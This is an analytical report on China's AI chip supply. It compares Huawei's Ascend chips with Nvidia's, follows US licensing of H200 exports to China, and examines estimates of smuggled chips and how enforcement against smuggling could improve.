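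As CXMT expands, the weakness of Huawei's chips should come to matter nearly as much as its shortage of memory by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which multiply to a gap of almost 200 times. By 2028, it expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times but the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, for a total of about 100. Huawei would then be making roughly a million H100-equivalents a year from domestic HBM.

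### Ascend chips beside Nvidia's

| Chip | Available | Peak speed (thousand trillion operations per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.75 at 16 bits | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 at 8 bits, 2 at 4 bits | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 at 8 bits, 2 at 4 bits | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 at 8 bits, 4 at 4 bits | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
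| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 at 8 bits, 8 at 4 bits | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2 at 8 bits | 80 GB | 3.3 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13.5 at 4 bits | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia VR200 | Late 2026 | 35 at 4 bits (training) | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |

The Ascend figures come from Huawei's latest roadmap, which Tom's Hardware reported in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* in September 2026. Huawei had brought the 960DT forward by three quarters, and it plans an Ascend 970 for 2028 and a 980 for 2029.

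The 950 has lower total processing performance, the measure used in US export controls, than the 910C. McGuire thinks this could mean that SMIC is struggling, and that TSMC made most or even all of the dies in the earlier chips. Huawei's switch to smaller dies would fit with SMIC struggling, because smaller dies help most when yields are poor.

The 950 is still an improvement for some work. On paper, it would run a model in 8-bit floating point about a third faster than the 910C, because the 910C has no built-in mode for that format. The 950 nevertheless counts for a third less in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI rates the 910C by its 16-bit speed relative to the H100's.

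The PR and DT versions of the 950 have the same logic dies but different memory. Huawei built the PR for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt, many tokens at once. Slow memory doesn't slow prefill much, so Huawei can save its scarce HBM for the DT, which is for training and generating the answer.

Early tests of the 950DT fit its specifications. DeepSeek measured the chip's inference speed at about 30% to 40% of the speed of Nvidia's B200, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*. The 950DT has half the B200's memory bandwidth and much less than half its arithmetic speed.

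The 960DT should have more memory bandwidth than the B300, but it may need foreign memory to get it. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Huawei has told some customers the chip will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix HBM, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. A Shenzhen broker put the price of one HBM3E unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is a 36-gigabyte stack, the eight in a 960DT would cost about $32,000, more than Epoch AI's rough guess of $20,000 for an entire 950DT.

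### What linked systems recover

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them into what it calls supernodes or SuperPoDs. CloudMatrix 384, the cloud version of its Atlas 900 A3, spreads its Ascend 910Cs over 16 racks and can perform 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. Each chip can send data at 400 gigabytes a second even when all the others are sending, compared with 900 in the NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips.

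A faster network reduces the time chips spend waiting. Huawei's rotating chairman said that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in large clusters of ordinary servers, according to 杨 (2026), in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*. 李 (2026) reported in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场* that another Huawei executive claimed the company's network lets a 100,000-chip cluster train at 35% of its peak speed instead of 20%. If so, 100,000 chips on that network would do the work of 175,000 running at 20%, without any more HBM.

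That claim is at the limit of what better communication could achieve. If communication takes up a share *c* of training time, eliminating it speeds up training by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *c*). A rise from 20% to 35% is a factor of 1.75, so communication would have to take up at least 43% of the time, and Huawei would have to eliminate nearly all of it. Huawei's simulations gave a factor of 2.75, which would require a share of at least 64%. That simulated gain looks too large unless other changes contributed to it.

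Larger systems also have less uniform networks. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD can in principle connect 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets covering 1,000 square metres, though the version Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had only 1,024 chips. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't give every pair of chips in the full system a full-speed connection, so data going to a distant chip must share narrower links. The system should still suit mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many sub-networks. Spreading the sub-networks over more chips leaves each chip with less to store and read, and most messages between chips are tiny.

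Xu said the full system would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's next rack. That rack has 72 chips, so by Huawei's figures, each Nvidia chip would have as much computing power as about 17 Ascends.

The cost of matching Nvidia depends on the job. Epoch AI's rough prices are $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, so the chips needed to match a rack of 72 B300s would cost:

| What the buyer wants to match | 950DTs needed | Cost of the 950DTs | Cost of 72 B300s | Memory in the 950DTs | Memory in 72 B300s |
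|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed | 486 | $9.7 million | $2.9 million | 70 TB | 21 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 144 | $2.9 million | $2.9 million | 21 TB | 21 TB |

For inference that depends on memory bandwidth, Huawei's chips are competitive on paper in price and memory. The price comparison is out of date, though, because Huawei and several competitors have since raised prices by 20% to 50%, according to Reuters. Matching Nvidia's arithmetic speed with Huawei's chips would take more than three times as much HBM, the part China has least of. Linking chips can give one developer a powerful machine, but it leaves fewer chips for everyone else.

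Linking so many chips takes a lot of electricity too. An NVL72 is small enough to use copper cables, but Huawei needs optical ones to connect distant racks. For a new system with 4,096 chips, Huawei says it replaced about 48,000 ordinary optical modules with 5,500 of its own design and saved more than 550 kilowatts, according to Heute's *Huawei zeigt KI-Supercomputer mit 4.096 Prozessoren*. The ordinary design would therefore have needed nearly 12 modules per chip and used at least 134 watts more per chip than the new one.

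Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes of 910Cs by September 2026, up from about 300 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). At full size, 1,000 supernodes would contain 384,000 chips. Even in McGuire's high case, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks.

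### Other designers want the same parts

Other Chinese companies compete with Huawei for domestic HBM and SMIC's advanced wafers. Cambricon is a specialist AI chip designer whose customers include ByteDance. Two internet companies also design chips, Alibaba through T-Head and Baidu through Kunlun. Smaller designers include Biren, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. T-Head and Cambricon are already testing CXMT's HBM3E.

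We can't simply add their production plans to Huawei's, because they share CXMT's supply of HBM. If T-Head gets a million of CXMT's stacks, Huawei gets a million fewer, and the national total changes only if one company gets more computing power out of each stack than the other. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as its competitors grow. Chips that don't use HBM do add to the total, and several designers are building inference chips without it.

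Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power that Chinese designers produce. Dividing its 2026 estimate for Huawei of 880,000 H100-equivalents by 80% gives about 1.1 million for all Chinese designers, or roughly 5% of Nvidia's output.

Huawei admits it can't meet domestic demand. DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Some companies that switched to Ascend chips in the autumn will wait until the second half of 2027 for delivery, according to 聯合新聞網.

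## Chips that China may buy legally

Before a company in mainland China can use an American AI chip covered by the licensing rules, BIS has to license the sale and Beijing has to let the chip into the country. Since April 2025, each government has blocked chips that the other was willing to allow.

The number of export licences is a poor guide to the number of chips in Chinese data centres. A careful count distinguishes between chips licensed, shipped, cleared by Chinese customs, and installed. News reports often present the number of chips licensed as the number installed.

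### The H20

Nvidia could sell its H20 chip to Chinese companies without a licence until April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia it needed one. In July the Trump administration said it would grant the licences. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China.

By then the Chinese government was blocking the sales. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reported that a new directive was forcing Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia chips over security concerns. Nvidia had promised its Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s, equivalent to roughly 105,000 H100s, and it stopped production. The US government had reversed its policy twice in four months, and the chips still did not reach their buyers.

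### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. A module of eight H200s would cost about 1.5 million yuan, compared with 1.2 million for eight H20s, and would have more than six times the arithmetic speed.

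The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule for these sales on 15 January 2026. Officials review applications case by case and can refuse one even if it meets every condition.

To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is well within both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, with a TPP just under the limit at about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits. The older thresholds did not limit bandwidth.

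The rule also caps volume. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of shipments to customers in the United States, which are counted from the chip's first commercial sale. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to US customers, it could send 500,000 to China. A chip sold only in China would have a cap of zero. The rule's introduction states the cap in terms of shipments, while the binding text measures both sides in total TPP. Both give the same limit for a single model of chip, because every unit has the same TPP.

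The seller must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for US users. Nvidia could meet this condition fairly easily with chips already in stock, but it would be harder with new production while TSMC is busy.

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications, though it can test a sample rather than every chip. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must pass through the United States on their way to China. The government collects its 25% as an import tariff, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. It may have chosen a tariff over another revenue-sharing deal because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

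The remaining conditions concern the customer. The seller must certify that the chips are not for military use, describe the buyer's physical security and explain how the buyer will screen people who use the chips remotely. It must also list any intended cloud customers from China, Russia and six other places. A cloud provider may not pass models trained on the chips to anyone outside that list without BIS's permission. Much of this information must come from the Chinese buyer, and the laboratory test of a chip's capabilities cannot show where the chip ends up.

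Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. An application to send H200s to an Alibaba data centre in Hangzhou would therefore get case-by-case review, while an application for one of its data centres in Malaysia would still face a presumption of denial.

### From licence to data centre

The H200's progress shows how far apart the four counts can be. The first two rows also include AMD's MI325X.

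| Stage | Reported number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to ship | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| BIS approved | 879,868 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | November 2026 |
| Let into mainland China | About 10,000 each for several companies | By November 2026 |

The figures for applications and approvals come from licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. BIS had approved about a quarter of the chips requested. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips to each of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and that AMD could sell similar numbers to ByteDance and Tencent. The ride-hailing company DiDi had approval for 24,780 chips from Nvidia and 75,000 from AMD. The repeated 75,000 looks like a cap on each supplier's sales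 to one buyer.

The approvals are politically awkward for the administration. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the car maker BYD are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists approvals for these four companies that add up to 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. The department replied that its rule had added significant national security requirements.

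None of the licensed chips had reached a buyer by May. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few, Outlook India reported.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story published by CNA. Under BIS's rules these chips have already reached China, because the US treats Hong Kong as part of China, but Beijing has not yet let them into the mainland. Counting them as installed would be a large mistake, since they amount to 600,000 H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's total production in 2026.

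The figure of 600,000 H200s is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this covers the whole Hopper generation, not only the H200. At the planned price of about $27,000, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. One possible explanation is that Nvidia or its distributors still own most of the chips and Nvidia will record the sales later. Until someone explains the difference, the stockpile is best treated as a rough figure.

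On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The company's long-serving chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before. He returned on 23 November, but The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* predicted that his return would bring Chinese companies little relief.

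Nvidia's halt does not affect the chips already in Hong Kong. Beijing could still release them, which would sharply raise China's installed total even with Nvidia's shipments at zero.

Chinese companies have also turned to a weaker Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card. CNA reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If the card needs no licence, its TPP must be below 4,800, or about 0.3 H100-equivalents. Three million would then add at most about 900,000 H100-equivalents, but Nvidia would still have to make and deliver the cards.

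### Why Beijing withholds chips that its companies want

Chinese companies badly want the H200. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight of the chips, about three times the price a year earlier.

Beijing's main motive seems to be protecting domestic chipmakers. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they might be allowed to buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prioritize Chinese chips for inference. CNA put the possible total at fewer than 200,000. An earlier proposal would have required companies to buy domestic chips in a set ratio to H200s, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Fear of spying is less likely to be the main motive, because it would give officials little reason to make an exception for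 training, which is some of the most valuable work these companies do.

Imported H200s would not reduce Huawei's sales this year, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, but they could reduce its later sales. A company that builds its systems around the H200 will keep writing software for Nvidia's CUDA, and it may be reluctant to switch when Huawei has chips to spare. Chinese chipmakers also need to persuade investors that they will still have customers when new factories open.

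Security worries probably play some part too. Beijing gave them as its reason for the H20 directive, and its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in its chips, which Nvidia denied. American plans to track exported chips will add to the suspicion. A Chinese official could reasonably object to equipment that reports its location to a foreign company, even if it has no back door.

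The evidence for bargaining is weaker. Trump allowed H200 sales after trade negotiations with China, and Beijing may not want to look as if it needs the concession. Keeping the chips in Hong Kong also gives Beijing a reserve it could approve quickly if the November restrictions on rented computing power cause a serious shortage, or if it wants to offer Washington something in later talks. But Beijing could have these options without having planned them.

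### The H200 beside Huawei's best chip

For training, the H200 is well ahead of any chip China can make in quantity. It has about twice the 8-bit speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT, so replacing 100,000 H200s would take at least 200,000 950DTs. That is more than 60% of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The larger cluster would also need more network links, and its owner would have to move software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN.

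The gap in specifications is much smaller for inference. The 950DT has about the same amount of memory as the H200 and 83% of its bandwidth. The gap in real performance may be larger. In DeepSeek's tests, the 950DT reached 30% to 40% of a B200's speed, and the H200 has 60% of a B200's memory bandwidth. If the H200's speed is also 60% of a B200's, the 950DT would be half to two-thirds as fast as the H200.

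Chen Jing, an analyst at a Chinese technology research institute, told Tao's newspaper that the H200's main strength is inference, and that chips from Huawei and Cambricon can already do many of the same tasks. The H200 does improve on the H100 mainly in inference, because the only important change was the memory. But its biggest advantage over Chinese chips is in training, the use that Beijing has reportedly been willing to allow.

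Huawei's next chip, the 960DT, is due in early 2027 and should match the H200's 8-bit speed with twice its memory bandwidth. If Huawei delivers it on time, the H200's remaining advantages will be its software and the number of chips Nvidia can supply.

### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Sigrid Wang of the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research told The Straits Times that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Another estimate is about 40%. The newspaper does not say whether Wang measured market share by number of chips, sales revenue or computing power, and the choice of measure can easily produce a gap that large.

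If Chinese companies bought equal numbers of H20s and Ascend 910Cs in a year, Nvidia would supply 50% of the chips, but only 16% of the H100-equivalents and 56% of the total memory bandwidth. Its share of revenue would depend on prices, and including smuggled chips would change any of these figures.

Market share figures also depend on the period they cover. Nvidia sold H20s freely in early 2025, so it could have held a large share of the Chinese market for the year as a whole even if it had lost its entire share by December, as Tom's Hardware wrote that month. None of these figures measures Nvidia's share of the chips already running in Chinese data centres, since companies keep using chips for years after they buy them.

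### Bills in Congress

Congress first tried to restrict these sales with the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before sellers could offer them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the annual defence bill in 2025, as Eastland reported. The January rule later adopted part of the idea by making exporters certify that Chinese orders would not delay American ones. An administration can withdraw such a rule more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

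Republican senator Jim Banks also sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, with Democrat Elizabeth Warren as co-sponsor. It would ban sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) adds that it would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports. Trump says he opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so for now the ban would mostly prevent him from reversing that position. The H200 is a generation older and would apparently remain open to case-by-case licensing.

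The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. At the end of November, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its software, which can track chips' locations for government audits.

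Both bills are due to go into the same defence bill as the MATCH Act, which Congress had not passed by 4 December 2026, according to Eastland.

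## How to estimate what is smuggled or obtained through front companies

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because nobody has a record of the whole trade, so researchers have to guess how much they are missing.

The estimate covers diverted chips, meaning those that physically reached China in violation of US rules, often through front companies that bought them for someone else. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

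### What each kind of evidence misses

Prosecutions give the firmest numbers for a single scheme, because investigators can obtain invoices and private messages, such as the encrypted texts described in Gerut (2026), *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. Most of these cases are still accusations. In the largest, the US Justice Department charged employees of the American server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of the servers as reaching China, though other passages suggest at least half did. A count of prosecutions will also be too low for recent years, because cases become public late. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary in the Supermicro case long before the indictment became public.

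Seizure figures mostly cover chips that did not get through. Malaysian customs found 72 servers with advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026 and another 30 in October, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Reuters reported in *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* that officials linked at least five cases to one syndicate, with seizures worth more than 100 million ringgit (about $24 million). The officials would not say where the servers were going.

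Customs and procurement records can reveal shipments that prosecutors have not examined, but only if they describe the goods accurately. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 suspicious shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought over about six months. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and says its figures almost certainly understate the trade.

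Resale prices show how scarce chips are, but not how many there are. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A higher premium could mean that enforcement has cut the supply, in which case smuggling would have fallen, or that buyers want more chips, in which case it would have risen.

Online advertisements are also a poor basis for estimating how many chips are smuggled or obtained through front companies. CNAS, a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces (CNAS 2025). Taken at face value, the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several dealers may advertise the same chips, or chips they only hope to get. Listings also leave out chips that large companies obtain for themselves, because those companies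 have no reason to advertise.

Company accounts show who paid for chips, but not necessarily where the chips went. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore, while goods shipped there made up less than 2%. Nvidia attributes this suspicious-looking gap to customers centralising their invoices through Singapore offices.

Interviews and photographs give the best view of the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers will talk to reporters. But dealers can exaggerate, and a photograph doesn't show whether a chip was imported legally before the controls began. The hedge fund High-Flyer, which founded DeepSeek, already had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls existed, according to a Financial Times report cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

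### Epoch AI's two counts

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. One estimate counts chips as they leave legitimate supply chains, and the other adds up what dealers sell inside China. Epoch AI ran each as a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a range.

The diversion estimate starts with 12 alleged cases, which range from a student with six A100s to Supermicro with about 80,000 chips. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s in computing power. Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for almost 90% of that computing power, so a mistake about either would change the total far more than a mistake about the other ten.

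Epoch AI then adjusted the total:

1. It assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips that seem to be missing from Megaspeed.
2. It took off about another 20% for inaccurate reporting.
3. It divided the result by the share of smuggling that comes to light, with a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%.

In a rough calculation with the Supermicro and Megaspeed figures at the middle of their ranges, the first two steps leave about 153,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000. A rate of 80% gives 190,000, and a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million. The full simulation has a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone accounts for nearly all of the range's width.

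Unfortunately, the detection rate is also the input with the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI borrowed from research on tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, at 33%. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but it is still an analogy. (A note in the study gives the range as 10% to 60%, which would mainly raise the low end of the estimate.)

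The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI used 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer per year. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips per dealer, which gives roughly 120,000 chips. Epoch AI then scaled up its results, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters could find.

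Sales per dealer is the weakest input to this estimate, since the top of its range is 59 times the bottom. Epoch AI allowed for even larger dealers from April to July 2025, when the H20 needed a licence and the Financial Times found more than $1 billion of smuggled chips on sale. The resale simulation gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the whole period, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

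Epoch AI combined the two estimates by taking weighted averages of their random draws, which gave 660,000. The combined range is narrower than either original range. This is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are independent, because they will often offset each other. But both estimates rely on press investigations, and five cases appear in both. For a reader who suspects that the two have the same gaps, a range closer to 200,000 to 2 million is more appropriate.

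The yearly medians are close to earlier estimates, by CNAS for 2024 and ChinaTalk for 2025:

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips in 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents in 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents in 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

The agreement between these estimates supports them only mildly, because ChinaTalk built its figure on the CNAS one and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on CNAS's method. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips rose by two-thirds in 2025 but their computing power tripled, because smugglers had moved on to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

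Smuggled chips would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 at the median estimate, and more than half at the top of the range. Epoch AI did not make an estimate for 2026, and it was unsure whether smuggling would rise or fall after investigators broke up several large operations.

### A gap in the trade with Malaysia

In September 2026, Epoch AI tried to estimate smuggling by comparing trade records, a method that doesn't depend on anyone being caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). If both countries recorded everything the same way, the two figures would be about equal.

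False declarations in Malaysia would produce this kind of gap. The servers that Malaysian customs seized in October had papers describing them as electronic components, so they would not have appeared in the export figures for servers.

There are innocent explanations too:

- China generally records imports by country of origin. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong who sends it on to Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong.
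- One customs service may class a machine as a server and the other as computer parts.
- Goods that only pass through a Malaysian free-trade zone may not count as Malaysian exports.
- Import values usually include freight and insurance, and a shipment in late December can fall into different years. Neither effect is likely to explain a sixfold difference.

Even a real gap in the records would not show what the servers contained. Many servers contain no AI chips, and others may have held H20s, which needed no licence at the time. It would help to know whether Malaysia's server trade with other countries shows a similar gap. It would also help to know whether the gap with China widened when the controls tightened, because ordinary differences in record-keeping should produce a fairly steady gap.

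If the whole $3.2 billion difference were smuggled servers with the same prices and mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This figure can't be added to the 660,000 because it covers the same years and probably many of the same machines. It makes the lowest estimates of smuggling a little harder to believe, but gives no evidence about routes through other countries.

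### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei's largest known gain through a front company was nearly 3 million Ascend dies, rather than finished chips. TSMC made the dies believing they were for another customer, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo.

TechInsights' teardown of an Ascend 910B exposed the arrangement in October 2024. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, after the dies had reached China.

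The number of dies is uncertain. Patel and colleagues put it at about 2.9 million, while officials told CSIS that it was more than 2 million. Each 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million could make 1.45 million chips, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. With a packaging yield of 80%, that falls to about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Two million dies would give about 610,000 at the same yield. With either die count, this one scheme may have given China as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips.

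Huawei also needed four stacks of memory per die, or 11.6 million stacks for all 2.9 million dies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had stockpiled about 10.4 million stacks by the end of 2024, which would have been nearly enough.

These TSMC dies can make Chinese chip manufacturing look much stronger than it is. Most counts include Huawei's Ascend chips as domestic output, wherever the dies were made, because Huawei designs the chips and sells them as Chinese products. The 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's memory calculation contain about 1.5 million dies, and making them would have required about 1.9 million after allowing for packaging losses. TSMC could have supplied all of those dies. SMIC did make some, but Ascend sales in 2024 and 2025 are poor evidence of how many good dies it could produce. Projecting those sales forward as growth at SMIC is unreliable because it extrapolates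 from a stockpile that Huawei can use only once.

The total should include the TSMC dies in Huawei's Ascend chips only once. The cases listed in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate involve only Nvidia chips, so an Ascend with TSMC dies belongs under Huawei's output or in a category of its own.

### What is known about Megaspeed

According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips.

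The difference of 50,000 chips is why Megaspeed is suspected of sending chips to China. Some may have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia had not catalogued, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. C4ADS traced Megaspeed's complex ownership and found possible Chinese ties, but ownership would not show where the missing chips are.

Better physical evidence appeared in November 2026, when a rack of 72 restricted Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced the rack's serial numbers to a sample unit it had delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte says it had the necessary permits and a signed promise not to resell the rack to restricted destinations.

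Financing documents linked the rack to a Shanghai facility associated with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Gigabyte has not named its customer, so its statement does not show that the rack went through Megaspeed. The rack shows that such a machine can get from Malaysia to Shanghai, but it amounts to fewer than 200 H100-equivalents and does not account for the other 50,000 chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China," and said Nvidia would keep investigating, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. Both statements are about what Nvidia believed, so they could be true even if all 50,000 chips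 went to China.

Two days earlier, Huang had answered questions from House members behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, said Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China illegally, which Huang had previously denied, but that he did not say any were Nvidia's (WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026)). The committees plan to release a transcript, which should show how far his position has changed.

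The affair has already changed Nvidia's policies. In November, while Huang was out of his job after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, the board set up a permanent committee on national security and export controls, according to Hardwareluxx's *KI-Chip-Exporte*. Nvidia has since created a chief compliance officer post and a team to assess its customers' security risks. It has also reportedly told manufacturers to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, though The Rakyat Post links this to the US rule of 19 November.

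### What better enforcement would catch

More inspectors would be the simplest improvement. BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia in mid-2025, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). An inspector can notice that a data centre is too small for the servers its owner has bought. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the intermediary had no capacity to store or use most of what it ordered, so even a short visit might have aroused suspicion.

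An inspection shows only where the chips are that day, and BIS needs the host country's cooperation to carry one out. Inspections can also fail. One order for 2,400 chips on Epoch AI's list was large enough to trigger a compulsory check by Nvidia's staff, and Epoch AI still counts it as smuggled.

With better information about buyers, inspectors would know where to look. ChinaTalk argues that the United States needs a know-your-customer scheme to enforce even its existing rules. Malaysia's trade minister has similarly asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its records on them. Malaysia has required permits to re-export American AI chips since 2025, but permits do little to stop a shipment that customs officers don't recognise as AI chips.

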